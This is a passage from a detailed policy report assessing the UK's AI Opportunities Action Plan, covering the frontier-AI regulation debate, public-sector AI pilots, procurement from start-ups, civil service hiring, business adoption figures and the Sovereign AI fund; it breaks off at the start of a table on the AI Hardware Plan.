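Reynolds argues against an AI law because he fears that American and Chinese companies would withhold their best systems from a country with stricter rules. British businesses rely on those companies because Britain has no major developer of general-purpose models. Officials also worry that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cited. Engineers may well speak less freely to a testing body that can punish their employer.

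Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Delays also matter for security, because the same models that help attackers find flaws in software help defenders fix them.

But these figures are weak support for Reynolds. Britain has no AI act and still had delays, so other laws or the companies' own priorities must account for the 7%. The EU has the strictest AI law of any large market, yet companies released 89% of their models there without delay. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between the EU and Britain, it would have affected only four releases in every hundred. Companies seem willing to accept some paperwork to reach the EU's 450 million customers. Britain has less bargaining power because its market is much smaller, but a modest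 law looks unlikely to cut off its access to new models.

The MPs on Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the opposite case in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. They argued that people and businesses won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that the summer's incidents had damaged that trust. The committee used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion bigger after ten years, the same sum Clifford had hoped for by 2030.

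The committee praised AISI but thought its voluntary agreements were inadequate. The agreements don't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI thinks a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees. The last gap is the most serious, because a safety test is of limited use if the company can ignore the result.

It is harder to show that a law would increase adoption. A small accountancy firm deciding whether to buy an AI assistant probably cares more about mistakes and client confidentiality than about AISI's legal status. But a serious accident could quickly change that and lead firms to stop buying AI, including those that had never heard of frontier regulation.

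Reynolds also argued that no single country could pass such a law. Britain can't control how an American company trains its models in America, but Byrne is right that Parliament can set conditions for AI sold in Britain, as it does for cars and medicines made abroad. The government plans to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Byrne's committee wants it to use the position to seek an international agreement. Other countries may ask why they should accept rules that Britain itself has declined to adopt.

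The committee listed ten gaps in the law, some riskier to close than others. A power to stop a company releasing a model might well make some developers avoid Britain, but compulsory reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers would not delay any release. Ministers are already considering incident reporting for essential services through the cyber bill, and they could extend it to AI developers without running the risk that Reynolds fears.

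## AI in public services

Sixteen of Clifford's recommendations (R31 to R46) cover how the state uses and buys AI. He wanted officials to look for promising uses, test them cheaply, and then fund a national rollout of the ones that worked. By 2026 the government was running many tests, but its best example of large-scale use, software that reads chest X-rays, came from a fund that predated his plan.

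### Scan, pilot, scale

In the plan DSIT published, Clifford called his method "Scan > Pilot > Scale". He thought that the public sector already had some good uses of AI but that they were often small and cut off from each other.

| Stage | Recommendations | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | R31 to R33 | Officials match problems in public services to what AI can do | People who know the service, and others who know the technology |
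| Pilot | R34 to R38 | A team builds or buys a prototype and tries it on real work | Data, specialists, a small budget and a published evaluation |
| Scale | R39 to R42 | Other organisations take up the tools that worked | Central money, senior backing and compatible systems |

The other four recommendations (R43 to R46) are about working with companies and sharing results.

Suppose social workers spend their evenings writing up home visits. Scanning means noticing this and knowing that software can take notes well enough to help. A pilot might give the software to 30 social workers for three months and compare their paperwork with that of colleagues without it. If it helps, scaling means getting hundreds of councils to buy it, train their staff and connect it to their case records.

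Projects usually stall before that last step. A pilot can run on a small innovation budget, with borrowed data and an enthusiastic team, but a national service needs a permanent budget, security checks, a helpdesk and connections to computer systems that may be decades old. Councils and hospital trusts also make many of their own purchasing decisions.

In 2025 the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found few examples of AI being adopted successfully at scale, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. It also found that DSIT had no systematic way of gathering what departments had learned from their pilots. An earlier National Audit Office survey, cited in Government Transformation's *Focus*, found that 37% of government bodies had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it.

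Clifford recommended a scaling service with senior support and central funding (R39). DSIT promised only to scope one, and its progress report a year later did not describe any such service.

The government put more effort into pilots. The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, projects in areas such as health, probation, education and border control. According to the UK government's *AI Exemplars programme*, officials picked the projects that seemed most likely to improve services quickly, and expected to learn from failures as well as successes. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) calls this a "portfolio approach". It's a sensible way to run pilots, but it doesn't provide the permanent budget that a successful pilot needs.

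### Four tools in January 2026

DSIT gave the most prominence to four tools in health, local government and schools, and they had reached very different stages.

| Tool | Users | Effect DSIT reported | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray software | NHS hospitals, for 2.4 million scans | Faster diagnosis, with no figure | Wider use of diagnostic tools |
| Minute | 1,000 officials in 22 councils | Fewer hours spent on meeting notes, with no figure | A live service for all councils |
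| Extract | No figure | Two minutes to pull the main information from a planning document | Available to all councils by spring 2026 |
| AI tutoring | None yet, by DSIT's timetable | None yet | Tenders and school trials by March 2026 |

### Chest X-rays

The software marks anything that looks suspicious on an X-ray, such as a possible tumour, and can help the hospital decide which scans a doctor should read first. The 2.4 million scans were a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, which implies a total of about 7 million.

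The AI Diagnostic Fund allocated £21 million to 12 imaging networks, covering 66 NHS trusts. Lewis Silkin counted the fund among the Action Plan's achievements, but Clifford had already cited it as a success that the plan should copy. He liked it because one tender had brought the technology to dozens of hospitals that would otherwise have bought it separately, and he recommended more tenders of that kind (R40).

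In its progress report, DSIT said it had hit its target "to scale AI diagnostic tools nationally". The tools were in use across the country, but for only a third of chest X-rays. The 66 trusts are more than half of the acute trusts in England, so if they all used the software for every chest X-ray, it should cover about half of the total. The lower share suggests that some trusts were not using it yet, or were using it only for some patients.

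The £21 million price looks low, at less than £9 for each of the 2.4 million scans, although hospitals also have to pay for installation and training. At that price, even a small improvement in cancer diagnosis would probably be worthwhile.

Reading X-rays sooner helps patients only if the next steps also happen sooner. If a doctor reads an X-ray on Monday instead of Thursday, but the next free CT scan is a month away, the three days hardly matter. The useful measures are the time from X-ray to CT scan, the time from X-ray to treatment, and the number of healthy people who have unnecessary scans because the software flagged them. If trusts started using the software at different times, researchers can compare those that had it with those still waiting for it, which is a much better test than counting scans.

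Kendall did give one result for a different tool, writing in the same report that the NHS was using AI to halve treatment time for stroke patients. She cited no study, so readers can't tell how many hospitals this covered or what else had changed in them.

### Minute

Minute is a tool that records a meeting and drafts a summary. The 22 councils using it had an average of about 45 users each, and England has just over 300 councils. This was therefore a large pilot, although DSIT wrote that it had "scaled" the tool. The housing and local government ministry was developing Minute into a live service for every council.

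Other parts of government were using similar software. More than 1,000 probation officers had AI transcription for their meetings with offenders, according to Government Transformation. The officers are a good group to start with because they have to write up many conversations and should spend as much time as possible on the people they supervise.

A fair evaluation of an AI note-taker has to include the time spent checking its notes. Summaries can leave things out or attribute a remark to the wrong person, and a mistake in a child protection record could do real harm. If an official saves 40 minutes of writing but spends 30 minutes comparing the draft with the recording, the net saving is ten minutes. Evaluators should time the whole job for people with and without the tool, and the notes should be judged by someone who doesn't know which were made with it.

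Even a real time saving may not benefit the public. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, raised this in the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), a letter of 5 March to the head of the Cabinet Office. He also asked how the government had arrived at its "curiously specific" estimate that AI could save 26 minutes per person per day. He presumed that staff had reported the savings themselves, in which case the average might not represent what most people would save.

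Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a working day. A team of 17 would therefore save the equivalent of one full-time colleague, but the time would be spread across all 17 people. Managers would have to put it to use, for example by scheduling extra visits or hiring fewer agency staff. Clifton-Brown also asked whether the benefits would exceed the cost of licences, training and cyber security. Both questions apply to Minute as much as to the office software on which the estimate is based.

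### Extract

Extract turns old planning documents into searchable data. Councils hold many of these documents as scans, and a planner may have to look through several to find which restrictions apply to a site. DSIT's infographic gives Extract's time as two minutes per document but gives no comparable figure for a planner, so the saving is unclear.

DSIT also expected Extract to free up "thousands of hours" for council planning. Even 9,000 hours would come to less than 30 for each council in England. Better data might be more useful than the time saved, because developers could check a site's restrictions before paying for drawings. A good evaluation would have planners compare a sample of the results with the originals, since a boundary in the wrong place could lead a council to refuse or approve the wrong building.

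The government kept Extract when it closed other AI pilots in spring 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that Ian Murray, then the digital minister, told MPs that development would continue because Extract was among the tools with the highest public impact. When the article appeared on 5 May, DSIT's deadline for offering Extract to all councils was only weeks away. Even if DSIT met the deadline, availability is a weak measure of success, because councils still have to find their old documents, run them through the tool and correct the mistakes.

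### AI tutoring

AI tutoring had not reached the pilot stage in January 2026, although Kendall's foreword to DSIT's progress report said the government had "launched world-leading trials" in schools. Starmer's foreword correctly said it had "announced trials". The section on public services also describes the trials as announced, and says the government would launch tenders by March 2026 for companies to develop the tools with teachers and try them in schools.

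The 450,000 pupils are the children on free school meals in years 9 to 11 (ages 13 to 16) whom the tools "could support". This figure counts pupils the government hopes to help, so it shouldn't appear beside the 2.4 million X-rays as though both measured use.

AI tutoring is attractive because one-to-one tutoring is expensive and poorer families can rarely afford it. The government wants the tools to raise attainment and narrow the gap between disadvantaged pupils and the rest. Those aims need separate tests, because a tutor that helps everyone could still widen the gap if pupils with a quiet room and a good laptop use it more. The best design would give the tool to some schools at random, compare their exam results with those of the other schools, and report the effect on poorer pupils separately. A survey asking pupils whether they enjoyed using it would provide little evidence about either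 aim.

### The pilots DSIT closed

Murray's letter also announced the end of four tools from Humphrey, a set of AI assistants that DSIT had launched in January 2025:

- Redbox, which summarised policy documents and helped prepare briefings
- Parlex, which searched decades of parliamentary debates
- Caddy, a chatbot for Citizens Advice advisers
- Medguard, which supported pharmacists

He said the pilots had shown that AI could improve efficiency, but that "more modern, widely available platforms" had overtaken several of them. DSIT would move the staff to "frontline big bets" and to problems in areas such as social housing and education. It would also publish its lessons on the AI Knowledge Hub (R45).

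Closing Redbox was very likely the right decision. Any commercial assistant can summarise documents, and a small government team can't keep pace with companies that release new models every few weeks. A working pilot stage also has to end some projects. The decisions on Caddy and Medguard are harder to understand, because advisers and pharmacists deal with the public every day and seem to be the sort of frontline users Murray had in mind.

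Minute could be vulnerable for the same reason as Redbox, since commercial meeting software also writes summaries. Global Government Forum's account of the letter doesn't list Minute among the tools closed or kept. The other tool it lists as kept is Consult, which analyses replies to public consultations. Government Transformation reported that Consult had cut the time to review one response from hours to a median of 23 seconds, although hours seems a very long time for a single response.

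The government also seems to have been late with one of the quick wins it promised under R46, which was to scale up an AI tool for citizens by summer 2025. The most likely candidate is the GOV.UK assistant, developed with Anthropic, and Murray said in a March 2026 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that GDS was still running the pilot and would evaluate it afterwards. If DSIT meant another tool, its progress report didn't identify it.

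### Buying from start-ups

Clifford thought the state could do more for British AI companies by buying from them than by giving them grants. He wanted faster purchasing for pilots (R38), national tenders that new companies could win (R40), and contracts that required suppliers to keep considering newer technology (R43). DSIT reported three changes in January 2026.

AI Accelerator Tenders are meant to take a product from purchase to regional use in six months. DSIT published a tender in November 2025 for a tool to help planners decide applications. Regional trials are due by May 2026, which fits that timetable, and national use is due in 2027. The tool should initially halve the time the simplest applications take. Six months is very fast for government buying, but it leaves little time to check whether the tool treats similar applications alike.

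Companies also have a "single front door" at i.AI. A start-up no longer has to guess which of dozens of departments might want its product, and officials can learn what is on the market. But i.AI also makes its own tools, so it could be judging its competitors.

The AI Commercial Strategy is meant to settle when the government should build and when it should buy. It puts buying first and favours "challenge-led" procurement, in which officials describe a problem and companies propose solutions, instead of officials specifying a product in advance. This is close to what Clifford wanted. But in the spring DSIT paused a wider Digital Sourcing Strategy, which was due at the end of March and was meant to guide all departments on the same choice. Murray said staff would renegotiate major technology contracts instead. That may well save money, but those contracts are presumably with the large suppliers.

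The most relevant figure on start-ups comes from a letter DSIT sent to the Public Accounts Committee on 18 May 2026. *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary on the parliamentary tracking website Beyond the Vote, reports that 598 suppliers had access to the government's AI Dynamic Purchasing System, a list of approved companies that can bid for contracts. About 85% of them, or around 500, were small or medium-sized. It is encouraging that so many smaller companies can compete, but they may not have won any contracts, and a small or medium-sized firm may be a 20-year-old consultancy rather than a start-up.

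The published figures don't show whether start-ups won more work. To show that, the government would have to publish the number and value of AI contracts awarded to start-ups each year, including years before the Action Plan. Clifford had also asked for tenders that avoided commercial frameworks where possible, because new companies often find frameworks hard to join. Citing a long list of approved suppliers seems to do little to address that request.

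The committee had its own doubts about the government's wider reforms to technology buying. In June it wrote that it was "not yet reassured" about some of its recommendations that officials had marked as closed, according to Beyond the Vote. It still couldn't tell how departments would ensure they had enough people who understood both technology and contracts. These recommendations were separate from Clifford's, but the complaint is much the same as the one about "38 of 50".

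### How many tools are in use?

In January 2026 an MP asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government. Murray replied on 24 February that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism" that counted them all, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). He said work under the Action Plan was improving matters.

Clifford's method depends on somebody knowing what others have already tried. Without a list of AI systems, DSIT can't say what proportion of pilots were rolled out nationally, and departments may pay for the same idea twice. A full count would have limited value by itself, since a spam filter and a system that helps decide asylum claims would each count as one.

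The nearest thing to a list is the set of records that departments publish under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which describe what each tool does and how they use it. The standard is compulsory for departments and for public bodies that deal directly with the public, though it isn't law. A team asking for money for a tool the standard covers must commit to publishing a record before it gets the funds. This is a reasonable way to enforce the standard for large purchases, but it works less well once the team has the money, or when staff start using an AI feature that is added to software they already have.

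### Old computers and later deadlines

The Public Accounts Committee has followed up its 2025 report more persistently than anyone else. In the May letter, Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior official, asked for more time on most of the recommendations it covered.

| What DSIT had to do | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what old computer systems cost | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Track the money for replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
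| Improve how government buys AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Strengthen digital leadership in departments | June 2026 | December 2026 |

Mian said measuring costs had been delayed because DSIT needed time to put enough resources in place, which it had since done. He said DSIT and the Treasury were building stronger funding controls, with departments reporting results every six months. He also pointed to reorganisations of the government's commercial teams, and said the new dates would keep the work "robust, feasible and aligned" with other priorities.

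PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) reports that DSIT had already postponed the funding controls once, from January to May 2026, to build a more ambitious system. The system is meant to stop departments from spending money meant for cyber security and old computers on other things. The delay is partly justified, since weak controls delivered on time would be of little use, but it made it easier for departments to divert the money in the meantime.

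Old systems are probably the biggest practical obstacle to using AI in government. A model can't help a caseworker if the case history is in a database that no modern software can read, and connecting new tools to insecure machines creates risks for both. According to Beyond the Vote, the committee pressed this point in April, after DSIT refused to identify the most urgent systems within six months. The committee thought officials already had enough information.

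DSIT replied that its data dated from 2024 and took no account of repairs or deterioration since. According to Beyond the Vote, its severity scores also didn't reliably show where old systems wasted the most staff time. Despite these limitations, officials could have started with the obviously dangerous systems and refined the order later. Murray had called replacing outdated systems "our most urgent task" when he closed the AI pilots. Less than two weeks after Global Government Forum reported his remark, Mian postponed measuring the cost of outdated systems until autumn.

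The same correspondence contains one of the most promising results in this part of the plan. DSIT and the environment department tried AI coding tools on old systems, and the tools did nine months of work in four weeks, about ten times as fast. This is a single trial, and other systems may be much harder. But if the result holds even partly elsewhere, AI could help replace or update the old systems that are the main obstacle to its use. The government would do well to treat this as one of its "big bets".

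### Hiring

The committee's recommendation on digital skills is the one DSIT called complete in May, after sending an account of its reforms on the 11th. Clifton-Brown wrote back in June to ask about progress, so he evidently didn't think the matter was finished.

The government wants digital, data and cyber specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030. They made up 5.5% in April 2025, according to Clifton-Brown, and "approximately 5%" in July 2026, according to Mian (2026). In a civil service of about half a million, meeting the target would require roughly 25,000 more specialists in four years. Mian admitted that the government had no clear forecasts of how many AI staff it would need, and promised a plan in a workforce strategy due by the end of December 2026.

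Pay is part of the problem, as Clifford said in R36. DSIT planned to reform digital pay by March 2027, more than two years after he recommended it. Thirty-six organisations had adopted the existing pay framework by May 2026, but GDS can't make the others adopt it, according to Beyond the Vote. Departments control their own hiring, within limits on pay and headcount.

Those limits can be self-defeating. Mian explained that a department with the money and a clear need for a permanent specialist may still be unable to recruit one, so it hires a contractor instead. DSIT estimated that departments could save £105.5 million a year by adopting the framework and replacing contractors with staff. If that estimate is roughly right, relaxing the headcount limit for these jobs would be one of the cheapest reforms in the plan.

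### The AI Taskforce

Under Starmer, DSIT ran nearly all of this work. According to the UK government's *Harness the power of AI for the public good*, i.AI built and tested tools, GDS ran the Exemplars and wrote guidance, and the education department worked with DSIT on schools. Burnham's AI Taskforce, announced in July 2026, took over the lead on AI adoption across the public sector. It is part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office.

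The main advantage is authority, because DSIT could advise the health department or the Home Office but had little power over them. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service, while its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to Burnham (Cabinet Office). The agency that improves routes for buying AI is also part of the Cabinet Office, so the people encouraging departments to use AI are now closer to those who arrange the contracts.

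Ollie Ilott became the Taskforce's director general in August, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). He had been DSIT's interim director general for AI since August 2025, responsible for "AI opportunities" and the AI Security Institute, which he helped found (UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*). Keeping the same senior official should limit the loss of knowledge that usually follows when a prime minister abolishes a department.

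It's less clear who decides when they disagree. Narayan leads the Taskforce, Vallance chairs it and Ilott runs it day to day. Burnham also planned to have his own AI adviser. GDS, with its engineers and Exemplars programme, is in Nandy's culture department, and neither of the Cabinet Office's July announcements mentioned i.AI. The team setting the direction therefore doesn't control all the people who would build the tools.

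Onwurah, the science committee's chair, saw merit in spreading technology policy across government but warned that the changes risked "fragmenting these vital policy areas". Markson (2026), in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, reported that two weeks after Burnham took office, ministers still hadn't confirmed which teams were going where. All the deadlines that Mian had moved to the autumn and winter now fell after the break-up of the department that had set them.

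The government modelled the Taskforce on the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020, which Vallance helped set up. The comparison is too favourable to the new body, because the Vaccines Taskforce had to secure a few products for one urgent purpose, while AI adoption depends on thousands of separate decisions by hospitals, schools and councils, many of which don't answer to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office gave no budget when it announced the Taskforce, and the scaling service Clifford wanted would need one.

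Burnham's priorities have also made some of the recommendations outdated. R31 and R40 relied on Starmer's five missions and their delivery boards, while Burnham has emphasised the cost of living, devolution and social care (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He also scrapped the digital ID that Starmer had been introducing across government services. An AI assistant can explain the rules on housing benefit to anyone, but to tell someone why their own payment is late, it has to verify their identity. Without a common ID, each service will have to do this itself or rely on another shared sign-in, which makes the national system Clifford imagined in R41 harder to build.

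## Business adoption and the Sovereign AI Unit

The last four recommendations (R47 to R50) are about companies. Clifford wanted the government to use its Industrial Strategy to spread AI through the economy (R47), appoint AI champions for important industries (R48) and reach firms in every region through local organisations they trust (R49). He also asked for a new state unit that could partner with companies and secure Britain a stake in frontier AI (R50). The share of businesses using AI has since doubled, though most of the increase came before the government's programmes could have had much effect. The unit has backed at least six companies since April 2026, but the government is spending far more on buying British chips than it could have put into those six.

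### Reaching an ordinary firm

The government's June 2025 Industrial Strategy concentrated help on eight sectors, including advanced manufacturing, financial services and life sciences. The government appointed eight AI champions to go with them. DSIT also listed several practical schemes, including BridgeAI, through which Innovate UK, the state innovation agency, gives firms advice, funding and access to experts. Ministers announced an expansion of BridgeAI in the autumn 2025 Budget. Each AI Growth Zone gets £5 million to encourage local firms to use AI.

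In June 2026 the government added £200 million to train businesses and help them adopt AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026). It announced this alongside £1.1 billion for AI hardware (Stan, *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*, 2026), so less than a sixth of the combined total was for the firms that would use AI.

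| Scheme | Money | Firms most likely to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Six AI and technology programmes | £150 million | Priority sectors, with extra help for professional services |
| Robotics hubs and Made Smarter | £40 million | Manufacturers |
| BridgeAI expansion | No figure in the progress report | "Thousands" of firms in priority sectors by the end of this Parliament |
| Growth zone adoption money | £5 million per zone | Firms near the five zones |
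| Skills and adoption package | £200 million | Businesses generally |

An engineering firm with 40 staff near Airdrie could go to Made Smarter as a manufacturer, apply to BridgeAI, and benefit from the money for the Lanarkshire zone. A hotel of the same size in Norwich isn't in a priority sector or near a zone, so it may get little beyond the free online courses and whatever the £200 million package offers.

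The schemes are also small. Britain has about 1.4 million businesses with employees, so even if BridgeAI helped 10,000, it would reach only about 0.7% of them. The £200 million works out at about £140 per employer. Helping a few firms can still be worthwhile if their competitors copy them, but such copying depends on Innovate UK publishing what worked, what it cost and what failed.

### The champions' plans

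The champions published their first six adoption plans on 8 June 2026, four months after the dashboard came out. If R48 was among the 38, officials must have counted it for appointing the champions. The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) names the people responsible:

- Chris Dungey, advanced manufacturing
- Lucy Yu, clean energy (an interim plan)
- Sally Davies, creative industries
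- Katie Gallagher, digital and technologies
- Dave Hallett, life sciences
- Shaheen Sayed, professional and business services

The champions found much the same obstacles in very different industries. Staff lack skills, managers are unsure how to govern AI, firms struggle to get the right data, and pilots don't turn into everyday use. Each plan has recommendations for the government, industry and workers.

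The financial services plan was due that summer and probably came out in July. The Cabinet Office lists no plan for defence, the eighth sector. It updated the collection on 16 November, but only to correct figures in the creative industries plan. The champions are independent, so their plans don't commit ministers to anything. The government has published only an interim reply.

The bigger weakness of the sector champions is their coverage. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), the official survey of AI use, includes case studies of seven organisations. Probably only two, a design agency and an arts organisation, belong to a sector with a champion. The others include a hotel, a coach company, a fashion retailer and an outdoor play charity.

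### How many firms use AI

The latest official figure for business use of AI is 32%, up from 16% a year earlier (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. Real estate had the second-highest rate of any sector, at 45%.

This growth would have been hard to predict from the 2025 survey. According to Technopolis Group, which worked on the research, 80% of businesses were neither using AI nor planning to, and only 5% planned to adopt it. If every firm with plans had gone ahead, use would have reached 21%. The actual figure was 11 points higher, and that difference must have come mainly from firms that had no plans a year earlier.

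The government can't take much credit for the increase. The interviews ended before the champions published their plans and before ministers announced the £200 million, and the BridgeAI expansion was only a few months old. If the survey represents all 1.4 million employers, more than 200,000 extra firms took up AI in a year, compared with the thousands that BridgeAI is meant to help over a Parliament. A more likely explanation is better products, many of them built into software firms already had.

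Other surveys report very different levels of AI use. The British Chambers of Commerce and the technology company Atos found 54% of firms using AI, up from 35% in 2025 (IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged*, 2026). But a survey of 1,320 micro and small businesses found that only 21% used it regularly and 6% had made it part of daily work across the business (SMEweb's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*). The results depend heavily on which firms researchers ask and on whether trying a chatbot once counts as "using AI". The official survey is the best guide to the level of use because its sample represents businesses as a whole, and the chambers' figures also show a rapid rise.

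Most firms still don't use AI intensively. In June 2026, 15% of businesses with ten or more employees told the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that over half their staff used AI in their daily work. The ONS also found that the share of businesses using at least one AI technology had almost tripled since 2023, but the average number of AI technologies per business had changed little.

That is probably right, but the number of technologies a firm uses is a poor measure of how deeply it has adopted AI. One general-purpose assistant can now do work that would have needed several specialised tools in 2023. The share of staff using AI and the change in a firm's costs and output are better measures. The effect on jobs looks small so far, as only 4% of businesses that use AI reported that it had reduced their headcount.

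### The fastest in the G7?

Kendall wrote in January 2026 that Britain should become the fastest country in the G7 to adopt AI, and Reeves, as chancellor, promised a plan to achieve it (UK government). Neither made clear whether "fastest" meant the highest share of firms using AI or the quickest increase in that share. Britain could have the quickest increase while its share stayed well below the leader's, since countries that start low have more room to grow.

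There appears to be no official ranking of business AI adoption across the seven countries. The closest evidence is a study that found British small businesses had overtaken American ones, which Kelly (2026) reported on 27 November in *UK small businesses are charging ahead on AI adoption*. The result is encouraging, but it covers only small firms in two of the seven countries. Adoption estimates from British surveys of the same year range from 21% to 54%, so a fair comparison would have to ask similar firms in all seven countries the same question.

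### A stake in frontier AI

In response to R50, the government gave the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million in the June 2025 Spending Review to support "national AI champions", working with the state-owned British Business Bank (Pinsent Masons).

DSIT reported no investments in companies during the Sovereign AI Unit's first year. The unit instead gave out computing time, paid for data, and expanded the Encode Fellowship, a scheme to bring AI talent and venture capital together in Britain.

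The OpenBind consortium received £8 million to build a dataset for drug discovery. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and an AI model can learn to predict which molecules will attach if it is trained on enough measurements of the shapes involved. Those measurements require expensive equipment and a lot of time, and a start-up that paid for them would run out of money before it had a drug to sell. This is a good use of public money because many companies can use the same data, though foreign drug companies will also benefit if the consortium releases it openly.

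MACE, from the University of Cambridge, is a model of the forces between atoms. Researchers can use it to simulate new materials and rule out bad candidates without making them in a laboratory. The unit gave the project time on a public supercomputer, which is usually hard for university teams to get.

Both projects seem worthwhile, but neither gave Britain a share in a frontier AI company. In the same progress report, DSIT listed "operationalising" the unit among the work still to do. If DSIT counted R50 among the 38, it did so because the unit had been set up.

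### How the fund chooses companies

The government launched the unit's investment fund in April 2026 under the name Sovereign AI. James Wise of Balderton Capital, a London venture capital firm, chairs it. Ministers presumably wanted him because he knows the market well. The fund will need strict conflict-of-interest rules for any start-up that Balderton part-owns or is considering backing.

The UK Sovereign AI Fund's website, *Backing British AI Startups*, lists five fields in which the fund wants to invest: computing infrastructure, new kinds of AI model, health and life sciences, scientific discovery, and safety and assurance. The fund considers companies from their first funding round to rapid growth. Founders approach the team directly, and it invests on market terms, as a private fund would. There seems to be no public scoring system. That makes sense for a fund that has to move as fast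 as its rivals, but it makes favouritism harder to detect.

A successful company can get more than money:

- **Investment:** usually £1 million to £10 million in return for shares.
- **Computing time:** up to 1 million GPU hours, fully funded.
- **Recruitment:** visa decisions within one working day, and up to ten free visas for research staff, according to Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*.
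- **Data and contracts:** access to national datasets, and awards or contracts of up to £10 million.

The computing time is very valuable to a young company. A million GPU hours would keep about 115 AI chips running for a year, and is roughly 2% of what Isambard-AI can supply in that time. In April, Kendall said that several companies already had access and 30 more were in the pipeline. If all 30 received the maximum, they would use over 60% of the machine's annual capacity. They won't all need that much, but the size of these awards helps explain why evaluators of the AI Research Resource found demand close to its capacity. In June the government doubled the computing time available to firms the fund has backed, so academics may find it harder to get computing time.

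### Six companies and a large order for chips

Kendall announced the first two investments in April. *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) confirmed the two in chip companies. *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (Cabinet Office, 2026) and *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (Cabinet Office, 2026) cover the other two.

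| Company | Announced in 2026 | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | April | AI infrastructure |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April | A new AI company founded by David Silver, formerly of DeepMind |
| OLIX | August | AI chips |
| Potential Sciences | November | AI for designing medicines |
| Fractile | November | AI chips |
| Agon | November | Autonomous defence systems |

Ineffable Intelligence is closest to what Clifford had in mind, because Silver was one of the scientists who made DeepMind a world leader. The other five look like good companies for a state fund to support, but most would supply or use frontier AI rather than develop it.

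If the fund kept to its usual limit of £10 million, it has spent at most £60 million on these six, or 12% of its money in eight months. It was also a minor investor in at least one of them. OLIX raised a nine-figure sum in August, so £10 million would have been at most about a tenth of the round, and a smaller share of the company. A stake of that size gives the fund a share of any profit but little influence over what OLIX does.

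On 6 December the government announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three chip companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The contracts average £49 million, almost five times the fund's usual maximum investment. They are advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed specification. The chips will go into the AI Research Resource. Having a guaranteed customer also makes it easier for a start-up to raise private money. In June the government had said it would award the contracts that summer, so they were at least two months late.

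The government is now both a shareholder in Fractile and OLIX and one of their most important customers. It will be under pressure to say that their chips work well, and if they don't, it will lose money on both its investment and its purchases. Publishing how the chips perform on researchers' real tasks would help counter that pressure and help private buyers decide whether to buy them.

The fund also runs a £100 million procurement scheme. It opened on 31 August with four competitions, covering NHS productivity, efficient computing, defence systems and the security of AI agents. According to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, winners can get some of the money upfront and keep the intellectual property they create. Both terms matter to start-ups, which often can't wait months for payment and need to sell the product elsewhere.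 The fund's team, the departments involved and outside experts judge applications against published criteria, so the scheme is more transparent than the fund's investments.

### £500 million in a £6 billion market

The fund's website puts AI venture funding in Britain at $7.9 billion, or about £6 billion, which appears to be the figure for 2025. If the fund spends £500 million over four years, it will add about £125 million a year, or about 2% of that £6 billion.

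The Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology companies, found a similar proportion in past funding. Of the £20.2 billion that leading British AI firms had raised, the government had supplied £456.5 million, or 2.2% (City AM). By that measure £500 million is a big change, because it exceeds all the public money those firms had received. France has relied much more on state investment alongside private funds.

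A low share isn't a problem in itself, since a company that can raise money privately doesn't need public funding. About 400 AI start-ups selling business services have raised £8.3 billion. Even chip companies, which need a lot of money before they sell anything, have found investors. Fractile and OLIX have together raised more than £320 million. The fund also offers computing time, quick visas and a first government contract, which are harder to get from private investors than money, and companies would probably miss them more.

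The Coalition's other complaints are about the stages before a company needs the fund. One is that universities take an average stake of 16.1% in companies their researchers start, which is lower than a decade ago but still high by international standards. The Coalition also wants firms to pay no corporation tax on profits they reinvest. Smaller university stakes and the tax change could each affect far more companies than 50 investments of £10 million.

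### The hardware plan

Kendall published the AI Hardware Plan on 8 June 2026. City AM's *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain’s AI chip race* described it as a shift in focus from software and applications to the chips and infrastructure they run on. Ministers argued in the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) that AI is moving from general-purpose chips towards specialised ones, particularly for running trained models, and that this gives newcomers a chance to compete with the largest chipmakers.

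| Part of the plan | Money |
|---|---|
| A national AI supercomputer | £750 million |
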